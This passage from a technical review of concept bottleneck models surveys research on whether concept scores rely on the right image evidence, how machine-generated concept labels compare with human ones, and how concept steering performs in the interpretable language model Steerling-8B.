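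Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, examined bottleneck models for the knee and bird data with saliency maps, which shade each pixel by its influence on a score. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, turns a baseline image x′, such as random noise, step by step into the photograph x. Pixel i receives the value

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂g/∂xᵢ along the way)

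where g is the concept score. The values of all the pixels add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

The saliency map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg. The models had predicted the concept correctly on all these photographs, which came from the training set. Joint and independent training both produced such maps, so the species loss cannot be the only cause.

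Margeloiu and colleagues also trained knee models with a single finding in the bottleneck. Predicting the grade from the radiologist's value for that finding gave a root mean square error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the finding. Joint training gave an error of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten findings, so the single score must have carried information about the rest of the knee. Independent training gave an error of 0.58 to 0.79, close to the error from the radiologist's values. The knee labels are instance-level, so joint training can put information beyond the finding into its score even without pooled labels like CUB's.

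### Covering the relevant part

A more direct test is to hide the evidence and compute the score again. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) removed the head from a photograph of a bird, and the score for "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

One test covered many concepts at once by using the positions of body parts marked in CUB. It measured how often a square 90 pixels wide, drawn around the peak of each concept's map, contained the right part. Plain bottleneck models scored between 11.7% and 26.2% on eight networks. The square covers 16% of a standard 224 × 224 pixel image, so the lowest scores are no better than a randomly placed square would get. Post-hoc bottlenecks, which add concepts to a finished network, scored 34% to 46% on the five convolutional networks. These results cast some doubt on the idea that training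 a network on concepts ties its features to the right evidence.

Huang and colleagues blame the common practice of averaging features over all positions in the image before predicting any concept. Their model compares each position with learned "part prototypes" and predicts concepts from the best matches. With further training terms that keep deep features aligned with image positions, it scored 42% to 71% with no loss of accuracy. One of these terms uses a list of which concepts belong to the same body part, so the training includes some information about location.

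*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) compared how much a concept's score changed when the relevant part of the image was covered and when an unrelated part was covered. On CUB, the average change was 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for an unrelated part. The small change for the relevant part is not strong evidence of a fault, because most attributes are absent from any one bird, and hiding a black wing should not affect the score for "red wing". But if the scores depended on the relevant parts, the two averages should not be nearly equal. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects, the gap was wider, at 0.144 for the relevant part and 0.095 for an unrelated one.

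Raman and colleagues also built images in which a square or a triangle appears at each of several positions, independently of the others. A seven-layer network did well on these images when shapes were covered. Covering a shape changed that shape's score by 0.500, and covering another shape changed it by 0.052. The same network failed a harsher test, in which an algorithm searches for any change outside the shape's position that moves the score. The changes it found could move scores across almost their whole range. The researchers conclude that scores can depend on the wrong pixels even when the data contain no correlations to exploit. However, this kind of search can change the outputs of most ordinary networks by adding patterns that no camera would produce, so the covering test is a better guide to the evidence that normally determines a score.

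### When context is good evidence

Covering a part also has a weakness as a test, because a person who knows crows would still say that a crow's hidden wing is black. Suppose 95% of birds that otherwise look like the one in the photograph have black wings. The correct probability for "black wing" is then 0.95 when the wing is hidden, so covering the wing should hardly change a good score.

Now suppose the wing is visible and red, and that this view is 1,000 times less likely if the bird has black wings than if it doesn't. The odds of a black wing fall from 19:1 to 0.019:1, a probability of about 0.02. A model that uses context properly therefore gives 0.95 when the wing is hidden and 0.02 when it is red, while a model that ignores the wing gives 0.95 in both cases. Distinguishing the two models requires changing the wing's colour rather than just covering it.

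Context can also cause errors in the class layer, even when it improves the concept score. Take the invented knee with scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, weights of 2, 3 and 1, and a total of −0.4. A radiologist expects spurs where she sees sclerosis, and a network may learn the same association. If the sclerosis alone raises the spur score from 0.2 to 0.5, the total rises by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, from −0.4 to 0.5, and the decision becomes "severe" because the class layer has counted the sclerosis twice. Sequential training can compensate by giving the spur score less weight, but that weight is then too low when a radiologist confirms a real spur.

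### Changing one attribute and nothing else

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, ran the colour-changing test with synthetic photographs. An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay, so the researchers generated an image of a generic bird with a yellow crown at the same time. During the early steps, they averaged the two images wherever they were similar, which carried the yellow crown over to the blue jay. They then let the images develop separately in the later steps.

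For each pairing of a species with a new attribute, they made 500 images and kept the 50 in which a vision-language model was most confident that the attribute had changed. People then checked samples. The final set has 38,400 images of 33 species, with 32 attributes swapped in. Volunteers identified the new attribute 94% of the time.

The table shows how often each model predicted the attribute now in the picture and how often it predicted the one that was no longer there. The last column gives ordinary concept accuracy on real photographs.

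| Model and concept labels | Predicts new attribute | Predicts removed attribute | Concept accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck, class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint bottleneck, class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Concept embedding model, class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Independent bottleneck, per photograph | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint bottleneck, per photograph | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |

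Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is a little harsh, because most birds lack most attributes, so a sensible model predicts "no" by default. The results in the first two rows are more worrying, because those models predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one, even though their accuracy on real photographs was about 97%.

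The embedding model appears to do much better, but its concept accuracy of 81.3% is suspiciously low. Another model in the study, with a separately trained network for each concept, detected the new attribute only 0.39% of the time and still reached 79.4% on real photographs. A model can apparently get close to 80% by almost always predicting "no", so 81.3% is not a strong result.

The artificial look of the images could explain part of the failure, but probably not most of it, because a standard bird classifier had correctly identified all 20 generated test images for each of the 33 species. The pattern of errors also fits a network that recognises a blue jay and then outputs the blue jay's list of attributes.

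### Tracing the accuracy of the bird models

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) traces species information through the labels, the scores and the image.

The pooled species lists agree with the annotations of individual photographs on about 82% of photograph–concept pairs, and on 84% if only the annotators' most certain answers count. A model that judged each photograph by what it shows would therefore match the lists about 82% of the time, but bottleneck models match them 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the models must be recognising the species. Annotators' mistakes account for some of the difference. But the 82% figure overstates how well the lists describe individual photographs, because two sets of labels easily agree on the many attributes a bird lacks. Bader and colleagues examined 17 attributes,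 counting only cases where the species list marks the attribute as present. The individual annotations agreed with the list in 57.5% of those cases.

Saralajew and colleagues next tested how well the concepts alone can identify a species. The best of three classifiers given all 112 annotations for each photograph named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with more than 70% for the image models. This is not the highest accuracy possible from the concepts, and they do not treat it as such. The annotations are noisy, their yes-or-no format leaves out shades of colour visible in the photographs, and the classifiers had only about 24 training examples per species.

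They then tested whether the species prediction uses the concept scores. They froze each model and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from the scores alone. If the probe does much worse than the model, the model is probably using information other than the scores.

| Model and concept labels | Model's own species accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
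| Joint bottleneck, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding, per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Joint bottleneck, per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

The class layer of an ordinary bottleneck receives information only through the concept scores, so its 3.6-point gap must come from the probe's shortcomings. These may also explain part of the embedding model's 7.2-point gap. The 15-point gap in the third row is harder to attribute to the probe, because a probe on that model's concept vectors recovers 68.6%. The missing information is in those vectors, which the user never sees.

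Rounding the concept scores makes almost no difference under class-level labels. Each species has its own list of yes-or-no answers, so the rounded scores are enough to identify it.

### How much of the bird each score can see

Species information can also enter through the scores themselves if the network predicts "curved beak" from the whole bird's appearance. To measure this, Saralajew and colleagues used BagNets, networks in which each feature depends on a small square patch of the image. For every concept, the model compares each patch with a learned vector and uses the highest cosine similarity as the score. They trained these models on the concept labels alone and fitted the same kind of probe.

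| Region each feature can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The most informative comparison is between the whole image and 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the picture. Switching to patches lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5, so much of the species information in the full network's scores is not needed to predict the concepts. The last row is less informative because its concept accuracy is below what a model could get by predicting "no" every time. Its scores may identify few species simply because they predict the concepts poorly.

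Adding the species loss to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Joint training therefore reduced concept accuracy even when each score was computed from only a small patch of the image.

A localisation test shows that these scores do not reliably respond to the right evidence, even though the figure of 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support. Each score comes from one known patch, so finding its evidence doesn't require a saliency map. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept.

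| Body part | Class-level labels | Labels per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model usually predicted wing and tail concepts from the head, because the head is the best guide to the species and the species determines every concept label. Labels for individual photographs reduced this bias but didn't remove it. The results for tails and legs were no better than chance under either kind of label, where chance is about 7%, the share of the image covered by a circle of radius 34 pixels. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different body parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. The patch was nearer to the correct part 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with individual ones, where chance is 50%.

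### Scores that stay still while the decision changes

For models without such patches, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept names. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, twice as much as blurring a random area did. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user watching the scores would see almost no change in them even when the prediction changed.

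This result has two limitations. A large change in the logit can barely change a probability near 1. For example, a fall in the logit from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982. The blur itself may also have changed some decisions, whichever part it covered.

Blurring the part a concept names lowered the 33-pixel model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, by 0.437. Most of this drop came from concepts about the head, whose scores fell by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for concepts about other parts.

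Saralajew and colleagues limit what they conclude from the audit. It covers one dataset, with noisy labels. They did not test every combination of design choices, and replacing a ResNet with a BagNet changes more than the patch size, so they do not claim to have measured exactly how much each cause contributes. They compare each model only with itself because the embedding model used a different network and different cropping from the patch model. They tested whether the scores depend on the evidence a person would check before making a correction, but they did not test corrections themselves.

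### What hard scores fix and what they leave alone

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these tests into a standard set and applies it to six kinds of bottleneck model. It uses CUB and two photo collections with outlined object parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. The set includes the swapped-attribute test from *SUB*, a leakage measure (the CTL of Parisini and colleagues), and the share of a saliency map that falls inside the outlined part. It also measures whether the regions highlighted for a concept look alike across images.

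They also introduce purity, which measures how much better each labelled concept matches one score than any other. For a label and a score, they add the uncertainty that remains about each once the other is known, and call the sum VI. Agreement is 1/(1 + VI), and purity is the best agreement minus the second best, averaged over concepts. If the "wheel" label has a VI of 0 with its own score and 1 with the next best match, the "metallic" score, its purity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A perfect score can therefore have low purity if the concepts themselves usually occur together. The measure also favours hard scores, because any variation in a soft score among the "yes" cases adds to VI.

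On CUB, five of the six models had concept accuracies of 95% or 96%. The sixth, which added the leakage penalty from *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, had 72%. All six detected only 28% to 34% of the swapped-in attributes, which repeats the earlier result with different training runs and several newer models.

Hard scores nearly eliminated leakage, but how much accuracy they lost depended on the concepts. PartImageNet has 40 part labels for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true part labels is only about 12% accurate. The hard models reached 9% to 10% and the soft ones 71% to 75%, although both predicted the parts almost perfectly. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore have come from something other than the yes-or-no concepts. On CUB, where the concept lists nearly identify the species, hard and soft models were about equally accurate.

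But hard models were no better at using the right evidence. They detected 31% to 34% of the swapped-in attributes, against 28% to 33% for soft models, and still predicted the removed attribute about half the time. Rounding doesn't change which pixels the concept predictor uses.

### How far to trust the maps

Alshami and colleagues also found weak localisation, but their figures are uncertain because they depended far more on the saliency method than on the model. For the plain bottleneck on CUB, the share of the saliency map inside the correct part of the bird was 28% with Grad-CAM, 65% with Guided Grad-CAM and 22% with Input×Gradient.

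Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient also rank the models differently. The correlation between their rankings was −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only six models, but the rankings differ too much to show which model is best grounded. Alshami and colleagues nevertheless include the Grad-CAM share in a combined "intervention risk" score, which they describe as a heuristic.

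A low share may also be weaker evidence than it seems. The shares of about 5% on Pascal-Part are hard to interpret without the sizes of the parts, because a map spread evenly over the image would place 5% of its weight on a part that fills 5% of the image. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. For a ResNet-50 and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual map has 7 × 7 cells, each larger than the bird's eye in many images.

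Margeloiu and colleagues had already suggested that existing saliency methods might not suit bottleneck models. The evidence against the bird models no longer depends on those methods, because the tests with swapped attributes and known patches support the same conclusion without using saliency maps.

### Class-level labels or concept supervision

CUB is an unusually bad case, so these failures could be due more to its pooled labels than to training on concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this possibility with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts are the individual cards, the class is the poker hand, and every label is correct and describes something visible in the picture.

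When the cards appeared in varied combinations, the maps for most concepts placed 70% to 80% of their positive weight on the right card, compared with the third that an even spread over the three cards would give. Furby and colleagues then gave each type of hand one fixed set of cards, which makes the labels class-level. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most maps no longer singled out the right card. For example, the two and four of hearts appeared only in the straight flush, so the network could not learn which label belonged to which card. The four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two hands alongside different cards, were among the exceptions.

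Concept supervision can therefore produce scores that depend on the right evidence, but even perfectly accurate labels can fail to produce them if the combinations of concepts never vary. This also explains why labelling each bird photograph separately helps only a little. Real blue jays still have blue crowns, so a network that recognises the species still predicts most of the labels correctly. In the *SUB* test, labelling each photograph separately cut false detections of the removed attribute from 48% to 26% for the independent bottleneck, but detection of the new attribute also fell, from 41% to 33%.

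CLIP and similar models, which were not trained on CUB's concept labels, have a milder form of the same problem. They picked the removed attribute from a list of options 18% to 27% of the time, compared with a chance level that Bader and colleagues put at 9%. Pooled labels make the shortcut perfectly reliable, but it exists because some features nearly always occur together and a label such as "yellow crown" does not mark where the crown is in the image.

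### Tests on medical images

Findings on x-rays vary more independently than the attributes of a bird species, so the results might be better. Furby and colleagues trained bottleneck models on chest x-rays from the CheXpert dataset. With labels for each x-ray, the maps differed between findings, while with class-level labels they all highlighted similar areas. The labels may not fully explain this difference, because the class-level versions of the dataset had between 636 and about 45,000 images, compared with 223,414 in the full set, and the models trained on them had a concept accuracy of 58% to 64%, compared with 75%. Even maps that differ between findings may highlight the wrong areas.

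Researchers have also checked the maps of other recent radiology systems, which are not bottleneck models, against doctors' judgments. For *RadPRISM* (2026), which learns 19 concepts from the text of radiology reports, radiologists reviewed 200 chest x-rays and judged the attention map correct in 85% of cases and the yes-or-no finding correct in 83%. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the system's developers, counts a hit when the model's attention falls inside the region that marks a finding. It reports hit rates of 78.7% for fractures on bone x-rays and 90.2% for findings on chest x-rays.

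The report argues that a hit rate is fairer than exact overlap, because a model can attend to the right region without tracing the edge of a lesion. That is reasonable, but a hit is easy when the marked region is large, as it is for an enlarged heart. Attention in the right place also does not show that a fracture score would fall if the fracture were absent. Testing that would require editing the fracture out of the X-ray and leaving everything else unchanged, as Bader and colleagues did with the blue jay's crown.

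## Comparisons of expert labels with labels made by other models

Labelling ten findings on each of the 36,369 knees that Koh and colleagues used would take radiologists more than 360,000 judgments, which few projects can pay for. Since 2023, many bottleneck models have instead taken their concepts and labels from other models, and some discover features first and name them afterwards. This makes bottleneck models possible in fields where nobody has labelled anything, but it removes the expert labelling that tied a model's score for a concept to what an expert means by it.

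### Labels from a language model and CLIP

Oikarinen and colleagues introduced the label-free concept bottleneck model in 2023. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) explains how it and related models work.

In this approach, a language model, rather than an expert, generates the list of concepts. A developer gives the model the names of the classes and asks which features help to identify them. The original list for the CUB birds had 370 entries, including "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10".

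Annotators would have looked at every photograph and answered yes or no for each concept. In the label-free version, CLIP turns the photograph and the concept's phrase into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them serves as the label. A cosine has no natural cut-off between yes and no, so it has to be compared with the phrase's average over the training images. If "black wing" averages 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a photograph with a cosine of 0.27 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

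A linear layer on a frozen image network learns to reproduce these similarities, and a second, sparse linear layer learns to predict the species from the standardised scores. People supply only the species labels.

Because both layers are linear, the model can classify well even with a meaningless list of concepts, as the experiments with random strings showed. Tapli and colleagues therefore suggest checking a list before training. They turn an image's standardised similarities into probabilities with a softmax and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. For four concepts with similarities of 3, 0, 0 and 0, the entropy is 0.53, compared with 1.39 if all four are equal. High entropy can expose a useless list, but low entropy shows only that CLIP favours a few concepts, which could be the wrong ones.

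### Features first, names afterwards

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, reverse the order. They start from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions have no names. The method then goes as follows:

1. A frozen image network turns each patch of an image into a vector, and the autoencoder's dictionary supplies thousands of candidate features. An expert would have supplied a short list of named concepts.
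2. An ordinary classifier, the teacher, learns the task from the same network's output.
3. The method picks features one at a time. It finds the images on which the features chosen so far predict the teacher's output worst, looks for patches that the teacher relies on and the chosen features miss, and adds the feature that best accounts for the remaining error. An expert would have picked concepts because they matter to the diagnosis.
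4. A class layer learns to predict the class from the first few features as well as from all of them, so it can stop early on easy images.
5. An automated agent proposes a name for each chosen feature, which it can test by editing images. An expert would have had the names from the start.

In the third step, a candidate's score is the length of cᵀR divided by the length of c, where c holds the candidate's activations on all the images and R holds the remaining errors. Suppose the error is 2 on the first of three images and 0 on the others. A feature with activations (1, 0, 0) scores 2, which is higher than the 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 for a feature with activations (1, 1, 1), because it is active only on the image with the error. On a set of ten everyday classes, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped identify chainsaws.

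The resulting bottlenecks matched or beat the teacher's accuracy on most of six image datasets and came within two percentage points on the others. On five of the six, they used 16 to 60 times fewer features than a linear classifier on the whole dictionary. On three of the easier datasets, 27 features or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the bottleneck's full accuracy. The skin-lesion dataset needed 135 features to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%, which is a lot for a dermatologist to check.

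Stammer and colleagues say that the method makes the bottleneck faithful to the teacher, but not necessarily correct. If the teacher relies on a ruler that doctors place beside suspicious moles, the method will look for a ruler feature. A person reading the list of features might well notice it, especially if the list is short. But the experiments judge a feature's quality by whether the images that activate it resemble one another, not by whether an expert would recognise it as a concept. Stammer and colleagues leave checking the agent's names to future work.

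### How machine labels compare with people's

Debole and colleagues compared labels from three machine labellers with the existing labels in three datasets, Shapes3d, CelebA and CUB. Shapes3d has computer-drawn objects with 42 concepts, such as "red wall", and the task is to spot a red pill. CelebA has photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses", and the task is to predict the person's recorded gender. Every model used the dataset's own list of concepts to keep the comparison fair.

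The existing labels are described as expert annotations, but that overstates the expertise behind them. A program generated the Shapes3d labels, crowdworkers supplied the CUB ones, and the CelebA concepts include "attractive" and "big nose". The comparison is therefore between machine labels and the best reference available.

In this table, precision is the share of a labeller's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the reference "yes" labels that the labeller also marked "yes". Both are averaged over concepts.

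| Labeller | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The Shapes3d results are very poor, even though a small child could do the task. Each image has five of the 42 concepts, so a labeller that assigned concepts at random would have a precision of about 0.12. LLaVA's precision was 0.13. Debole and colleagues suggest that the models did poorly because the artificial images differ too much from their training data.

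The high scores on the birds look too good. In Bader and colleagues' check, annotations of individual photographs confirmed only 57.5% of the attributes on the pooled species lists. A detector that sees the same photographs should not recover 90% of them, so information about the species probably entered the labelling. For LLaVA, the source is clearly the prompt, which gives the class before the question about the concept. If the class is blue jay, the model can answer from what it has learned about blue jays without using the photograph.

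These labellers are also old. The study's version of LLaVA, LLaVA-Phi3, was a small model even in 2025, and Debole and colleagues expected larger ones to do better. The figures describe the labels used in many published concept bottleneck models, but a labeller built on a model from late 2026 would probably do much better on coloured shapes.

### Whether task accuracy reveals the difference

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested the same kinds of model and added Derma, a set of skin-lesion images labelled by an expert. In the next table, F1 measures performance on the task and AUC measures the quality of the concept scores. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

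| Dataset | Task F1, people's labels | Task F1, label-free | Concept AUC, people's labels | Concept AUC, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| CUB | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Derma | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

On the first three datasets, task performance barely reveals the problem. The label-free bird model identifies species about as well as the model trained with people's labels, although its concept scores are slightly worse than guessing. In the 2025 experiments, the network underneath the bird models had already learned to classify CUB, so it contained the species information before anyone added concepts.

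Task performance can still expose some failures, so a poor score is a reason to check the concepts, though a good score doesn't show that they are reliable. Performance dropped on Derma, and another CLIP-based model, LaBo, reached only 0.27 on the birds. The choice of labeller also matters. A bottleneck trained on Grounding DINO's labels had a concept AUC of 0.91 on the birds, but the doubt about species information in those labels applies to this score too.

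People's labels did not always produce less leakage. The 2025 paper adds the concepts one by one to a simple classifier, starting with those whose true values correlate least strongly with the class. Leakage is the average amount by which the model's scores outperform the true labels. On CelebA, it was 0.41 with people's labels, 0.53 for the label-free model and 0.99 with LLaVA's labels. On the birds, it was 0.10 with people's labels and 0.01 for the label-free model. Scores that carry little information of any kind also have low leakage, so a low value is not very informative when a model's concepts are wrong.

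The fault behind the label-free model's fall in accuracy after 50 corrections on CIFAR-10 must lie in how the model uses its labels, rather than in machine labelling itself. The "true" values in that experiment were CLIP's own labels, so no human judgment was involved. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also trained a hard bottleneck on CLIP's labels, and the same 50 corrections raised its accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3%. The label-free model's class layer learned from continuous similarities, so a user who wants to enter "yes" has to replace a similarity with some stand-in value, whereas the hard model's class layer expects a 0 or a 1.

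### How far a few labels from people go

Between labelling everything and labelling nothing, there is the option of labelling a few hundred images. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues used 340, which was between 0.7% and 7% of each training set, and spread their labels to the other images with a Gaussian process. This method assumes that images with similar embeddings have similar concepts. It sets the correlation between two images at

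exp(−d²/2ρ²)

where d is the distance between their embeddings and ρ is a length that the method learns.

In a simplified case with ρ = 1, one labelled image has a concept value of 1, and the prior guess for other images is 0 with variance 1. For an image at distance 0.5 from the labelled one, the correlation is 0.88, so the estimate is 0.88 and the variance falls to 0.22. At distance 3, the estimate is about 0.01 and the variance stays near 1. The variance therefore distinguishes a confident "no" from a lack of evidence, and the method uses it to choose which concepts to ask people about next.

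This table gives the F1 of the concept predictions.

| Dataset | Label-free | 340 images, ordinary bottleneck | 340 images, Gaussian process on CLIP | 340 images, Gaussian process on DINO | All images, ordinary bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

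A few hundred labelled images helped far more than CLIP's labels for the whole collection. This benefit appeared with DINO, an image network trained without text, so it does not depend on a model that has learned the concepts' names. The hybrid sometimes beats full labelling, but the comparison favours it because it uses a stronger image network than the ordinary bottleneck. With DINO's embeddings, a plain linear probe trained on the same number of images matched or beat the Gaussian process on CelebA and Derma, so the Gaussian process is not always necessary.

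The figure of 340 labels also doesn't apply to every project. Derma's seven "concepts" are the types of lesion, and the task is to say whether the type is benign or malignant, so the expert was labelling diagnoses. Rare findings are harder to cover. If a finding is present in 1% of x-rays, a random sample of 340 will include about three or four examples of it, which is too few to cover most of its combinations with other findings.

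Removing labels from a complete set can make them seem less necessary than they are. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* deleted 70% of the CUB concept labels at random, and the accuracy of an ordinary soft bottleneck fell only from 67.5% to 65.3%. But the training set has about 24 photographs per species, so about seven of them kept any given label, and pooling by species makes those seven labels identical. In the knee data, each missing label would be a fact about one patient that no other label repeats.

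How the labels are spread across images also matters. On CIFAR-100, with a tenth of CLIP's labels, a hard bottleneck reached 60.3% when the labels were scattered over all the images and 53.7% when a tenth of the images were fully labelled. The latent-class model did about equally well either way. Radiologists spend much of their time opening and studying the film, so labelling ten findings on one knee may still take less time than labelling one finding on each of ten knees.

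### Marking where the evidence is

A yes-or-no label leaves out something an expert could easily add, namely where the feature is. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, train with outlines of the relevant regions as well as labels. Their model computes the evidence for each concept at every position on a 16 × 16 grid and averages it to get the concept score. Three extra training terms use the outlines:

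- The image features inside an outline should match that concept better than any other.
- Evidence should be positive inside the outline and negative outside it.
- Disrupting the outlined region should lower the score more than disrupting another region of similar size in the same image.

For a lamp, disrupting the shade should lower the score for "shade", while disrupting part of the base should not change it. After training, the model needs only the image.

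Yan and colleagues compared the new model with twelve other bottleneck models on six datasets, including CUB and CelebA. They used Huang, Song and colleagues' test of whether the peak of a concept's map falls near the right part. The new model beat the best competitor on each dataset by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. With labels and outlines on only 5% of the training images, it still beat the best competitor on all six, by 3.4 to 29.3 points, and its class accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of that of the version trained with full labels.

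A small amount of richer labelling can improve grounding more than a large amount of ordinary labelling. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because most of the other models were trained without outlines, and the test measures exactly the skill that outlines train. Yan and colleagues point out that the features at one position can encode information from elsewhere in the image, which is why they added the third term. A swapped-attribute test like *SUB* would be a good next step, since it changes the attribute without disrupting the picture.

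### Concepts inside a language model

Experts can't label all the text used to train language models, because it runs to trillions of words. Sun and colleagues applied concept bottlenecks to language models in 2025, and the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), an outside analysis of the model's structure, describes it as the largest public language model that is interpretable by design.

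*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from a pipeline called Atlas, rather than from experts who choose the concepts and read the passages. Atlas extracts hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merges them into just over 33,000 concepts. A trained annotator model then labels passages from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, more than a trillion tokens in all.

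The concepts sit between the main network and the layer that scores each possible next token. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model splits its internal vector into three parts: the roughly 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 features it discovers itself, and a residual for whatever remains. A token's score is the sum of their contributions. In an invented example, the word "aspirin" might get 1.5 from labelled concepts, 0.8 from discovered features and 0.7 from the residual, for a total of 3.0, half of it from labelled concepts.

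This breakdown is exact, unlike a saliency map, but it would be just as exact if the concepts were misnamed. Madsen and colleagues report that in larger models, more of each prediction comes from concepts and less from the residual. This is encouraging, but discovered features outnumber labelled ones three to one, so a small residual does not by itself show that predictions come mostly from labelled concepts.

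The unlabelled part can also duplicate the labelled part. An earlier design for generative models, which Madsen and colleagues describe as background, discourages this by pushing the unknown vectors towards being perpendicular to the known ones. But perpendicular vectors can still carry the same information. If a discovered feature is active exactly when "medication" is, suppressing "medication" leaves the copy in place.

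Adding concepts seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models across a thousandfold range of computation, adding concepts caused a small loss of efficiency that stayed constant as the models grew. The concept module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters.

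The evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest is weaker. Madsen and colleagues found that larger models predict the concept labels more accurately and that their concept vectors match the names more closely. But a model that predicts Atlas's labels perfectly also reproduces Atlas's mistakes, just as the bottlenecks that learned from CLIP reproduced CLIP's. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* also gives examples in which an intervention removed an unwanted concept from the text, but selected examples cannot show how often this works.

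### An outside test of steering

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether adjusting concepts could correct Steerling-8B's errors. They gave the model 400 short medical cases. Doctors had judged 144 of these to be hazardous, and the model recognised 51 of those. For each type of hazard, the researchers found the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between recognised and missed cases, and set those activations to new values.

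On the 132 hazardous cases that a doctor wrote for the study, the best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct answers. Surprisingly, this setting switched off the hazard-related concepts. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct answers, but the difference between the two settings was not statistically significant.

The model could barely do the task even before steering, so this result is less damning than it looks. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. Guide Labs describes the release as a base model, meaning it hasn't had the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In the doctor-written cases, it flagged 36% of the hazards. If it had answered each of those cases again at random, with a 36% chance of flagging the hazard, it would have corrected about 36% of its misses and lost about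 64% of its correct answers. Steering with random concepts corrected 31% and lost 62%. Much of the apparent effect of steering may therefore be random variation in the answers of a model that is close to guessing.

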